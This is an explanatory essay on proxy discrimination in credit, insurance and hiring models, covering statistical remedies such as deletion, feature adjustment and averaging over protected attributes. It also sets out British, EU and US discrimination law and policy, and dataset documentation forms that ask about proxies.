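Prince and Schwarcz suggest, as one option, requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. A health insurer could then charge for the cost of diabetes itself, but not for what diabetes indicates about a customer's ethnicity. That sounds like a fair compromise if a model can separate the two.

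### Deleting the column

US lenders usually deal with proxies by removing them. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed about reducing bias described "drop-one" analysis, in which a lender removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity has shrunk.

In the lending example, a model that uses only district gives group B an average predicted risk of 16.4 per cent and group A 11.6 per cent, a gap of 4.8 points. Deleting district closes the gap, but only because the model has no other columns. Suppose the lender also records which branch each applicant uses. In both groups, 90 per cent of people in district N use the north branch, as do 10 per cent of people elsewhere. Without district, a retrained model will use branch instead, predicting 16.4 per cent for applicants at the north branch and 11.2 per cent for the rest. The gap between the groups is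 then 2.9 points. To close it, the lender would have to delete both columns, but a drop-one analysis only tests deleting one column at a time.

A lender can keep deleting columns, as Ceccon and colleagues did with the Adult data, until the remaining columns predict the protected attribute no better than chance. But each deletion also removes legitimate information, and a real lender might have little left to use.

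### Adjusting the column

Sharma proposes altering a revealing column instead. Length of credit history, for instance, helps to predict default but can also reveal old age. A lender could cap it at, say, twenty years, which would hide who has a forty-year history but still separate new borrowers from experienced ones. Sharma's "feature adjuster" automates this idea:

1. Choose a column that fails Sharma's proxy test.
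2. Train a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction for each person from that person's other columns.
3. During training, penalise the adjuster if any range of corrected values still has a high share of one group, and also if the corrections are large.
4. Give the lending model the corrected column in place of the original.

The lender needs data on group membership to train the adjuster, but not to assess new applicants.

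In simulated data, the columns that failed the test had ranges of values in which the group's share was 83 to 95 per cent. After adjustment, the highest share in any range was 24 to 45 per cent. When the original column was a strong predictor, the adjusted column kept 68 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost.

Sharma then returned to the Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Education had failed the test in this data for "some other race" (about 12 per cent of people). The table shows the highest share in any range of the column, and how much each version improved the model's ranking score compared with deletion.

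| Education column | Highest group share | Gain over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 14.9% | −0.0004 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted by decision trees | 15.4% | 0.0077 |

Adjustment kept about three quarters of the gain, while adding enough noise to hide the group to a similar extent eliminated all of it. The gain was small, though, since deleting education would have lost only about 0.01.

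More seriously, a flexible model may be able to undo the adjustment, because the correction depends only on the other columns, which the lending model also uses. If the adjuster adds two years of schooling for renters, a model whose inputs include renting can subtract them. The adjusted column reveals less by itself, but all the columns together contain as much information about the group as before. Sharma accepts that a combination of columns can still reveal a group and leaves that problem to other methods. The experiments measured only how revealing the column was and how well the model predicted, not whether the groups' results became more equal.

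### Averaging over the protected attribute

Another method keeps the column unchanged but changes how the lender calculates its weight. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed it in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* for cases where people object to variables such as postcodes and credit scores. They illustrated it with data from a US programme that selects unemployed workers for help finding a job. Lindholm and colleagues later justified essentially the same procedure mathematically and applied it to insurance.

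The first step, perhaps surprisingly, is to put the protected attribute into the model. As the lending example showed, a model that leaves out group gives district some of the weight that belongs to group. Once group is included, the model attributes the whole difference to it and gives district no weight.

The lender can't use this model directly, since it treats people differently by group. So it calculates each applicant's risk twice, once as if the applicant belonged to group A and once as if they belonged to group B. It then averages the two answers, weighted by each group's share of all applicants. Here everyone gets

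0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%

and the 4.8-point gap disappears.

A model that simply leaves group out also averages the two risks, but with different weights. In district N it uses the local shares, which are 22.6 per cent for group A and 77.4 per cent for group B:

0.226 × 10% + 0.774 × 20% = 17.7%

In general, if *x* stands for an applicant's other features and *d* for the group, leaving group out gives the sum over all groups of risk(*x*, *d*) × P(*d* given *x*). This in effect uses the other features to estimate the applicant's group, even if no one intended it. The new method gives the sum of risk(*x*, *d*) × P(*d*), which uses the same weights for everyone.

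Deleting district would also have given everyone 13 per cent, so this example doesn't show why someone would average instead. Suppose now that a factory in district N has closed, which adds five percentage points to the risk of every resident, whatever their group.

| Method | Predicted risk in N | Predicted risk elsewhere | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use district, leave out group | 22.7% | 10.9% | 8.3 points |
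| Delete district as well | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0 |
| Average over group | 18.0% | 13.0% | 3.5 points |

Averaging keeps the five points that come from the factory's closure and removes the 6.9 that came from inferring people's group. The groups still differ by 3.5 points because members of group B are more likely to live where the factory closed.

People who want equal results will see that remaining gap as a failure. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, examine the conflict with an invented case in which a customer's sex or ethnicity says nothing more about claims once the insurer knows two permitted features. Charging each customer their expected claim seems uncontroversial here, yet it fails three popular tests of group fairness:

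- The groups don't face the same spread of prices.
- People with the same claims don't face the same spread of prices in each group.
- People who pay the same price don't have the same pattern of claims in each group.

They also point out that the first test could bar one insurer from using a feature but allow another to use it, merely because the two have different customers. They call this puzzling and invite other views. It seems less puzzling given that the tests compare results between groups, while the pricing method's averaging only stops the insurer from using one feature to guess another.

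### What does averaging cost?

The averaged prediction is less accurate than one that uses group, and usually less accurate than one that leaves group out. In the original example, the lender predicts 13 per cent for everyone, which is seven points too low for group B and three points too high for group A. Suppose it earns $3,000 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $17,000 on a default, which makes 15 per cent the break-even risk. The three models would then lead to these results:

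| Model | Applicants approved | Of those, defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group | 700 | 70 | $700,000 |
| Uses district only | 690 | 75 | $570,000 |
| Averages over group | 1,000 | 130 | $400,000 |

Compared with the district model, averaging gives loans to 255 more people who will repay and 55 more who won't, and costs the lender $170,000. This is an extreme case, because the district variable was useful only for revealing group.

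In insurance, the cost mostly moves between customers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains that, under the traditional standard of actuarial fairness, a premium should equal the customer's expected losses. Averaging deliberately departs from this standard, so low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones. If enough low-risk customers leave for a cheaper insurer, prices rise for everyone else.

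Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the calculation with invented health-insurance data in which women make more claims than men and 85 per cent of smokers are women. If the insurer ignores sex, it expects 0.229 claims per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker. After averaging, the figures are 0.200 and 0.184, so most of the apparent effect of smoking came from sex. Women pay 53.6 per cent of all costs if the insurer uses sex, 47.8 per cent if it ignores sex, and 45.7 per cent after averaging.

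But the averaged prices cover only 110.8 of the 112 claims. To cover the rest, the insurer could raise every price by the same amount or the same percentage. It could also calculate the average as if women made up 48.3 per cent of customers instead of the true 44.8 per cent. This is allowed because any fixed weights prevent guessing, but somebody has to choose the weights.

The method can also raise premiums for people with a risky habit. If smokers were mostly men, and men made fewer claims, ignoring sex would make smoking look safer than it is, and averaging would correct this too. As Lindholm and colleagues say, the method isn't meant to make up for past or present injustice, and it works the same way whichever group is worse off.

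### When averaging can't be done, or doesn't help

A lender can't average over a protected attribute if it has no data on it. If it records only district, it knows that 17.7 per cent of borrowers in N and 10.9 per cent elsewhere default, but many different pairs of group rates could produce those figures. It needs protected data on past borrowers to work out which pair is correct. Imputing race would introduce errors, especially if the lender guessed it from addresses. Many US lenders would also hesitate to use real data on race in this way. Black and colleagues found that firms often kept such data from their model builders because they feared that using it would itself count as disparate treatment, the nearest US term for direct discrimination.

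Even an insurer that has the data needs enough people from each group with each combination of features. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. No men have one, so there is no data for estimating the claims of a man who does. The insurer has to drop the column or assume that sex makes the same difference whatever someone's education, which the data can't confirm. Each additional protected attribute makes the problem worse by adding more combinations. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative that handles several protected attributes at once.

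Averaging also cannot repair a biased label. Suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers really default in both groups and both areas, but slow clerks at the branch in district N record another 10 per cent of its borrowers as defaulters by mistake. The records show a default rate of 20 per cent in N for both groups and 10 per cent elsewhere. Within each area, the recorded rates are the same for both groups, so averaging changes nothing, and the model treats the clerks' errors as a real effect of the district. Group B gets an average predicted risk of 18 per cent and group A 11 per cent. Deleting district would work better here because it would give everyone a predicted risk of 13.1 per cent, which is still too high but equally wrong for both groups.

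### Searching for a fairer model

All of these remedies change a column or its weight. A lender can instead build many models and choose among them. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) starts from the fact that two models can be equally accurate overall but make opposite predictions about the same person. One may therefore approve far fewer members of a group than the other without being any better at predicting default. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative nearly always exists, and that firms should make reasonable efforts to find it.

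Sometimes the alternative uses different data. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical lender whose own model relies heavily on postcodes, when it could buy credit reports and use a model that reveals less about race. If the two models cost about the same, the postcode model is hard to defend. If the reports are expensive, the lender can argue that saving money is a legitimate business need.

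How much a search can achieve depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described generating thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. Others met resistance to any loss. One said some modellers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a common measure of performance if the existing model scored 0.5. The same person asked why a firm that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it can't accept a similar loss to reduce disparity. That is a fair question, although the losses could add up if the fairer model's performance also slipped before retraining.

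How lenders organise their work also hinders the search for fairer models. At some firms, the team that tested for disparities could tell the modellers to change a model but could not show them the test results, so the modellers had to guess what was wrong. Executives could also reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk of not using it.

A search works best when a model has many columns and much of the disparity is accidental. In the original lending example, it would find nothing useful, because group is the only thing that predicts default, so any model that predicts better than chance must treat the groups differently. A lender that picks the fairest of several thousand models should check it on new applicants, since some models may look fair on the test data by luck.

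### Why do the groups' outcomes differ?

The best remedy depends on what caused the difference in the records. If the records are wrong, the lender should correct them or predict something else, as the healthcare researchers did when they predicted illness instead of medical costs. Changing the inputs can at most spread the error more evenly.

If the records are accurate and a column measures a cause of default, such as a factory closure, there is a good case for keeping it and using averaging to remove what it reveals about group. If a column predicts default only through group, deletion and averaging both make sense, but averaging is safer when other columns could replace the deleted one. If the same facts mean different things for different groups, as women's and men's criminal records do in Broward County, ignoring the protected attribute may itself be unfair.

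Low savings are the most difficult case. They make default more likely, so Corbett-Davies and Goel's approach would keep them, as would averaging. But if one group has less in savings because lenders once refused its members' grandparents mortgages, an accurate model passes that disadvantage on. The lender can reduce the effect by giving savings less weight or by accepting more risk. Either option costs money, and statistics can be used to estimate how much, but not to decide who should pay.

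A lender could investigate by checking a sample of recorded defaults against borrowers' bank statements, and by adding income and savings to the model to see whether the weight on district shrinks. One institution in Black and colleagues' study used a quicker method. It compared a model's predictions with each group's historic default rate, and considered the model low-risk if it didn't widen the difference between groups. That meant treating the historic difference as justified without investigating its cause.

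## When does the law treat a proxy as discrimination?

A lender that keeps a proxy may have to defend that choice in court, and its defence depends on whether the applicant claims direct or indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The nearest US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

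### One lender, two claims

The lender whose model uses only district refuses everyone in district N, so it turns away 80 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A.

Suppose a manager chose district as an input because so many members of group B live in N. This is masking, and it counts as direct discrimination even though the model has no column for group. In Britain and the EU, a lender generally can't justify direct discrimination by race, however well its rule predicts default. This is hard for the applicant to prove, because the manager may never have written the reason down.

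Even if nobody at the lender thought about group B and a training algorithm gave district its weight, the applicant can still claim indirect discrimination, which doesn't depend on intent. She must first show that the rule disadvantages group B. Under British and EU law, the lender must then show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Avoiding losses is a legitimate aim, but proportionality is harder to show, since 255 of the 310 applicants the rule refused would have repaid, and income and savings might have predicted default just as well. US courts that hear disparate-impact claims take similar steps, asking whether the business needs the rule and whether a less discriminatory one would work as well.

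Either claim can arise without a computer. *If you're discriminated against*, from the British workplace advice service Acas, describes a business that advertises a senior sales job only to its own staff, as it usually does. Everyone who could apply happens to be a man. The business doesn't intend to discriminate, but this could still be indirect sex discrimination.

Direct discrimination can also be written openly into software. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a British medical school where, in the 1980s, an employee wrote a program to select students more consistently. He studied the selectors' past decisions and, to reproduce them, gave negative weights to women and to applicants who weren't white. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. If he had left out sex and race and let an algorithm imitate the same decisions using other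 variables, the applicants might have received similar results but would have had a harder case to argue.

### When a proxy is almost the attribute itself

Some criteria follow a protected attribute so closely that courts treat them as the attribute. Eastleigh, an English council, let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. In 1990 the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

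District N is a much looser proxy, because a fifth of group B lives outside it and some of group A lives inside. For proxies like this, the reason for the rule matters more. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had put meters out of reach, six or seven metres up, in a mainly Roma district because, it said, people there tampered with them. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, and could otherwise be indirect discrimination. It left the Bulgarian court to decide which.

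The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, but the court let her rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the practice harmed her too. The 70 members of group A in district N are in a similar position. The court has since applied related reasoning to disability. According to the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings* (2026), the court held that unpaid carers can claim indirect discrimination by association with the disabled person they look after.

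These categories are hard to apply to a trained model, because a court can ask why a company raised its meters but not why training produced a particular weight. If an applicant's district predicts default only by revealing her group, she could argue that the lender refused her because of her group. The lender could reply that nobody chose to use group. She avoids this argument if she claims indirect discrimination, which is probably why people more often describe accidental proxies as indirect discrimination, as the Dutch government did when it apologised for the student-finance checks.

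### Unfair differences that track no protected group

Suppose an online shop finds that people who use a certain web browser are less attentive to prices, and charges them more. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use this example to show a gap in the law. If browser choice has no connection with any protected attribute, these customers cannot claim direct or indirect discrimination, although many people would call the price unfair.

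Whether the law covers such cases depends partly on its list of protected grounds. EU equality directives use closed lists, so a claim must concern a named attribute, such as ethnic origin or sex. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list, which ends with "other status". With a closed list, a lender knows in advance what it must check. But a machine-learning system can create categories that no legislator thought of, such as people who apply after midnight on an old phone. Judges can extend an open list to cover these people, but this makes it harder for businesses to know what is lawful.

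Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks new rules are probably necessary but opposes a single set for all AI, because different sectors involve different values. Setting prices by a customer's browser may be tolerable for shoes but unacceptable for health insurance. Small price differences can also add up if the same people pay slightly more everywhere.

A category that seems harmless may still be a proxy. Browser choice might correlate with age, for example, so a company needs to test for that connection before it can say that ordinary discrimination law doesn't apply.

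### What the EU's AI Act asks about data

Courts usually consider discrimination after someone has suffered it. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act instead places duties on developers while they prepare data. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including most that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

Developers must, among other things:

- state their assumptions, especially about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent";
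- examine the data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, particularly where a system's outputs influence its future inputs;
- take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases; and
- identify gaps in the data and how to deal with them.

The first duty concerns target proxies. A company that predicted patients' costs would have to write down that it was using cost to measure need, and a reviewer could then challenge that choice. The second duty covers revealing columns and biased labels. However, the article sets no limit on proxy strength, and the assumptions developers state may still be bad.

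To check for bias, developers may need data that EU privacy law normally stops them from using, such as ethnicity, religion or health. Article 10 made a narrow exception for cases where such data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A European lender could therefore test its model using the ethnicity people had reported, instead of guessing it from surnames and addresses with BISG, a method used in the US.

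The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. It also proposed to let developers of systems that aren't high-risk use sensitive data to correct bias. A lender therefore can't rely on the dates in the 2024 text, but discrimination law already applies to its decisions.

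### LinkedIn's job adverts

Employers can discriminate before anyone applies, by choosing who sees an advert. *Targeted online advertising*, by the British recruitment industry's trade body, the REC, explains that an employer is probably discriminating directly if it shows a job advert to men because most of its past recruits were men. It also explains that other targeting criteria can be proxies for protected attributes and could lead to indirect discrimination.

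Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), has examined these tools with LinkedIn. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, which introduces a talk by the EHRC's AI compliance lead, lists current employer, education and group membership as apparently neutral attributes that can be hidden proxies. It warns that algorithms can steer women towards care and administrative work and men towards better-paid technical jobs without anyone intending it.

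Current employer can act as a proxy for sex. Suppose an engineering company wants experienced staff and shows its advert only to people at three rival firms. If nearly everyone at those firms is a man, few women will see it. The company could argue that it needs people with that experience, but a search by skill might find the same men and more women. The regulator is concerned that such targeting risks indirect discrimination and could reinforce the division of jobs by sex. This concern is not a finding that LinkedIn or any particular employer broke the law.

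Membership of a LinkedIn group can reveal more than a person's job. *Privacy win*, by the European digital-rights network EDRi, describes how campaigners created a harmless advert and aimed it at LinkedIn groups with names such as "Breast Cancer Survivors" and "Jewish Professional Networking Group". They also switched on a tool that extends an advert to people with similar attributes. They complained that this targeting broke the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for adverts. LinkedIn then limited its targeting.

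An employer that doesn't choose an audience for its advert can still reach mostly men, because the platform's software also decides who sees it. The imbalance might reflect who is qualified for the job. An auditor could test this by advertising two jobs that need the same qualifications, one mostly done by men and the other mostly done by women. If the adverts reach different audiences, qualifications can't explain the difference.

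### The US government turns against disparate impact

US law has recognised disparate impact since *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about job requirements. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the Supreme Court recognised it in housing in 2015. Federal agencies also applied the idea to software. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), several warned that automated systems can "correlate data with protected classes" and so produce discriminatory results.

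A year later, President Trump rejected disparate impact as a basis for liability. His order of 23 April 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), makes it US policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible" and requires all agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. It also told them to review pending cases, including those about credit and housing, and revoked presidential approval of some Justice Department rules on the effects of federally funded programmes.

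Trump argues that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. If any difference between groups can lead to an expensive lawsuit, a business may adjust its decisions by race to protect itself, and that is discrimination too. This risk is real and matters for the remedies that lenders use. A lender that searches thousands of models for one that approves more of group B is taking group membership into account, even if the chosen model never uses it.

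But the order exaggerates when it describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. A difference alone has never been enough to win a case. The applicant has to identify a practice that causes the difference, and the business can defend a practice it needs. *USA* (2025), from the legal network L&E Global, also notes that the "maximum degree possible" is narrower than it sounds. A president can tell federal agencies what to prioritise but can't repeal the 1991 law, and a rejected job applicant can still sue under it.

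### The credit rule

For lenders, the bigger change came in 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The old rule, from 1977, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" (another name for disparate impact). The new rule, effective 21 July 2026, states that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the government had taken that position. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

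The dispute is mainly about the wording of the Act. WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* summarises the bureau's argument that the Act, unlike some other discrimination laws, has no language covering effects. Opponents rely on history, and the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says that the new reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, and opponents have already sued.

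Under the new rule, the lender with the district model faces much less risk from the federal credit regulator if the proxy is accidental. It would still break the law if it chose district to avoid lending to a racial group. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on housing also still applies if the loans are mortgages. So federal law could allow the same column in a model for car loans but not in one for home loans.

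### "Unlawful proxies" on both sides

The Trump administration still treats some proxies as unlawful. At the end of July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance for organisations that receive federal money, with a section on "unlawful proxies". Under its central test, as given in a copy from the Utah Department of Workforce Services, neutral criteria that function as proxies are illegal if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected attribute.

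The guidance applies this test mainly to diversity programmes. DLA Piper (2025) reports that its examples include asking job applicants to show "cultural competence" or "lived experience" in order to judge their racial background, and recruiting in particular areas mainly because of their racial make-up. The guidance isn't binding, according to Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025), but an organisation that depends on federal money may not want to challenge it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* describes the guidance as a reinterpretation that forbids many activities previously understood to be legal.

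Some states use the same idea to protect applicants from biased software. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". California's rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected attribute, but leave employers to work out how strong the correlation must be. This definition is much broader than the federal one because it depends on correlation and not on anyone's purpose.

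Both sides would call district N an unlawful proxy if a lender avoided it because group B lives there. They disagree about a university that holds recruitment events in N because it wants more students from group B. The Justice Department's guidance treats this as discrimination, while supporters of such programmes say that inviting some people to apply takes nothing from anyone else. They also disagree about a model that penalises N by accident. The federal government would now mostly take no action, while Illinois and California would consider the model's effect.

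In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including both of these, responded to the federal position with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They write that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed, and that state and federal law still forbid unjustified disparate impacts. They also argue that looking at effects can "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination". This is a good practical argument, since a disparity is far easier for a refused applicant to measure than a manager's motive. However, the guidance creates no new obligations, and a court could disagree with it.

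The state laws may also face a federal challenge. Trump's April 2025 order told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that advocates fear newer federal policies could hinder states that want to regulate discriminatory AI. A lender that operates across the country still has to test for accidental proxies, at least where state law requires it.

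### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government also requires its suppliers to promise neutrality. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order directing agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

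In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models and to ask suppliers for documents about how a model works and how people may use it. Users also need a way to report answers that break the principles. If a supplier doesn't fix a violation and the agency ends the contract, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the model.

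Supporters of the order argue that a government shouldn't pay for software that puts an agenda above accuracy. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. A user who asks for a historical picture and gets an inaccurate one has a fair complaint, whatever the developer's motive. Supporters can add that the order covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

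Critics object that the order isn't neutral itself. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a "dogma", and the concepts it lists under that heading include unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks a model why American postcodes reveal race, an accurate answer has to mention redlining. Some readers may see this as history and others as the ideology that the order forbids, and a supplier that fears losing a contract may prefer a vaguer answer. The government, as the customer, also decides what counts as ideological, so the standard could change with each administration.

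The two principles correspond roughly to accuracy and value-freedom. An agency can check a model's dates and figures against reliable records, but it has no such test for the values behind a developer's choices. The order partly allows for this. In practice, a supplier whose product isn't neutral can still meet the second principle by disclosing its ideological judgements, for example by sharing the standing instructions it gives a model or the results of its evaluations.

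## What can documentation questions about proxies reveal?

A supplier can disclose a great deal about its data without mentioning proxies if nobody asks about them. Suppose the lender sells its table of past loans to an insurer. The insurer gets columns headed "district" and "defaulted", but does not learn who lives in district N or why the finance department counts a loan as defaulted once a payment is ninety days late. Somebody at the lender knows both, but may leave before anyone asks.

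Several groups of researchers have designed standard forms to record this knowledge. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from the electronics industry, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer questions about why and how they made it, what it contains and how people should use it. Gebru and colleagues want makers to read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans.

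The Dataset Nutrition Label, modelled on the nutrition panel on food packets, has similar aims. Its designers, Chmielinski and colleagues, warned that people who assume a system is neutral may never look for bias, and they want the Label to counter this. A form helps because everyone gets the questions, including people who don't suspect bias. According to Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, the designers noticed that they hesitated before eating food without a nutrition label. They hope people will eventually hesitate in the same way over a dataset without a Label.

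The argument is plausible, though the evidence for it is thin. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) reports a small online survey in which 74 per cent of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model. That could reflect haste as easily as a belief in neutrality. The Boston housing data are a better example, since scikit-learn's tutorials used them for years without mentioning the column about race. A documentation form can prevent such an omission only if its questions cover proxies.

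### Which forms ask about proxies?

Most ask about groups and sensitive data, and leave it to the makers to think of proxies.

| Form | What it covers about groups | Nearest thing to a question about proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Which subpopulations the data identify, and how | Whether any data reveal sensitive facts, such as ethnic origin |
| Nutrition Label, 2018 | Nothing compulsory | An automatic comparison with census figures on race |
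| Nutrition Label, 2020 | A yes-or-no badge for information about subpopulations | Warnings tied to particular uses |
| Nutrition Label, 2022 | Which subpopulations the data include | A panel headed "Inference Risks" |
| Data Card | Which human attributes the makers collected | Attributes that others could infer, and known correlations |

Gebru and colleagues' datasheet includes a question about sensitive data, with data that "reveals racial or ethnic origins" and locations among its examples. A careful lender would therefore list its district column, though one that looked only for a race column could answer "no". Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the makers inferred any data from other data and how they checked the result. The answer would reveal an imputed attribute, such as race guessed from a surname. They ask for a description of the outcome column, but not what that outcome stands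 in for. They say that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate construct validity, although the answers may show that validity is lacking.

The 2018 Nutrition Label is the only one of these forms that included a test for proxies. Holland and colleagues tried the test on a database of payments from drug and device companies to American doctors. Their software matched postcodes with the 2010 census and calculated how payments varied with the make-up of the population. Payments were slightly higher in whiter postcodes and slightly lower in rural ones. The same software would quickly show that recorded defaults in the lender's table are most common where group B lives.

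The test needs a column that the software recognises as a postcode, and Holland and colleagues worry that it might miss one headed "geographic area". The test also checks only for linear relationships. It would find nothing in a table with no addresses, even if the surnames were strong proxies. Holland and colleagues accept that many other proxies exist and that the Label could leave some biased data undetected.

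The designers dropped these statistics from the 2020 version because users said they wanted warnings about their own intended use. Users could now choose a purpose and see the relevant warnings, colour-coded by whether there was a known remedy. One Label, for data on housing in New York, included a useful warning that some counts of rent-stabilised flats were estimates, and explained how to find and remove them. But Data Nutrition Project's *The Dataset Nutrition Label* makes the Label's creator responsible for identifying the warnings, so a proxy appears only if that person already knows about it.

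The 2022 version has 51 questions, according to Data x Direction's *Data Tools*. The Data Nutrition Project's own summary lists intended uses, cleaning, reviews, subpopulations and risks, but not proxies. The "Inference Risks" panel, shown in Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project*, would be an obvious place to cover them.

The questions in Google's Data Cards come closest to addressing proxies directly. In the template from Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*, dataset makers list human attributes that they did not collect but that someone could infer "using additional methods". They also describe known correlations between fields and how these affect the use of the data, and they state whether the data are safe to combine with other datasets. Combining datasets matters in the lender's case because a district name means little to someone who doesn't have the census. But a maker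 who never looked for correlations can truthfully say that none are known.

General forms also miss problems specific to one field. A hospital that answers a general question about errors may not think to mention patients who never saw a doctor, even though their absence from the records makes diagnoses a less accurate measure of illness. Negar Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) adapted the datasheet to medical data in *Healthsheet*.

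### A specimen for the lender

Gebru and colleagues expect dataset makers to modify the datasheet questions, so the lender could add questions about proxies to any of these forms. Here are five, each with two possible answers.

| Question | Evasive answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does each column stand for? | "District: the applicant's district." | "District: where the applicant lived when applying. We use it as a rough guide to savings and job security, which we don't record." |
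| Which columns could reveal a protected attribute? | "None. We do not collect race." | "District has a proxy strength of 0.85 and branch 0.78, measured on 1,000 applicants whose group we know." |
| What does the recorded outcome stand in for? | "Defaulted: yes or no." | "We want to know who is able to repay. We record who was ninety days late, including some people whose branch posted their payments late." |
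| Who chose it, and why? | "It is a standard definition." | "The finance department chose ninety days over thirty because a lower default figure would please investors." |
| Which uses are unsafe? | "Users must comply with the law." | "Don't use the table to compare branches, or to assess casual workers. We deleted applications with an empty employer box." |

Four of the evasive answers could be true. A lender that says no column could reveal a protected attribute is wrong, because district and branch both do. But its answer sounds convincing alongside its claim to be unaware of race, since it doesn't collect that information.

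The informative answers give the insurer something to check or act on. In the earlier example with two branches, 74 per cent of group B and 18 per cent of group A use the north branch, so the proxy strength of branch is (0.74 + 0.82)/2 = 0.78. The insurer can see from this that deleting the district column would leave most of the information about group in place. It also knows from the answer about outcomes to ask for the number of days late. Google advises model builders to use a direct label if the data provide one, and the insurer can see from the same answer that this table does not.

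Questions about a dataset's suitable uses work best when its makers answer them column by column. A Google Research worksheet includes a question about which uses are suitable or unsuitable because of a particular attribute. In answering it, a lender might notice that its district column is harmless for planning where to open a branch but risky for approving loans.

In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson explain why evasive answers are so common. They sort questions by the level of detail required. A broad question might be whether the data contain sensitive attributes. A narrower one is whether the makers collected each attribute on purpose or whether someone could infer it. The most detailed is why the makers included it and how that might affect the data's use. Broad questions were the easiest to answer but the least useful. Detailed ones were the hardest because people had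 to put into words knowledge they had never written down.

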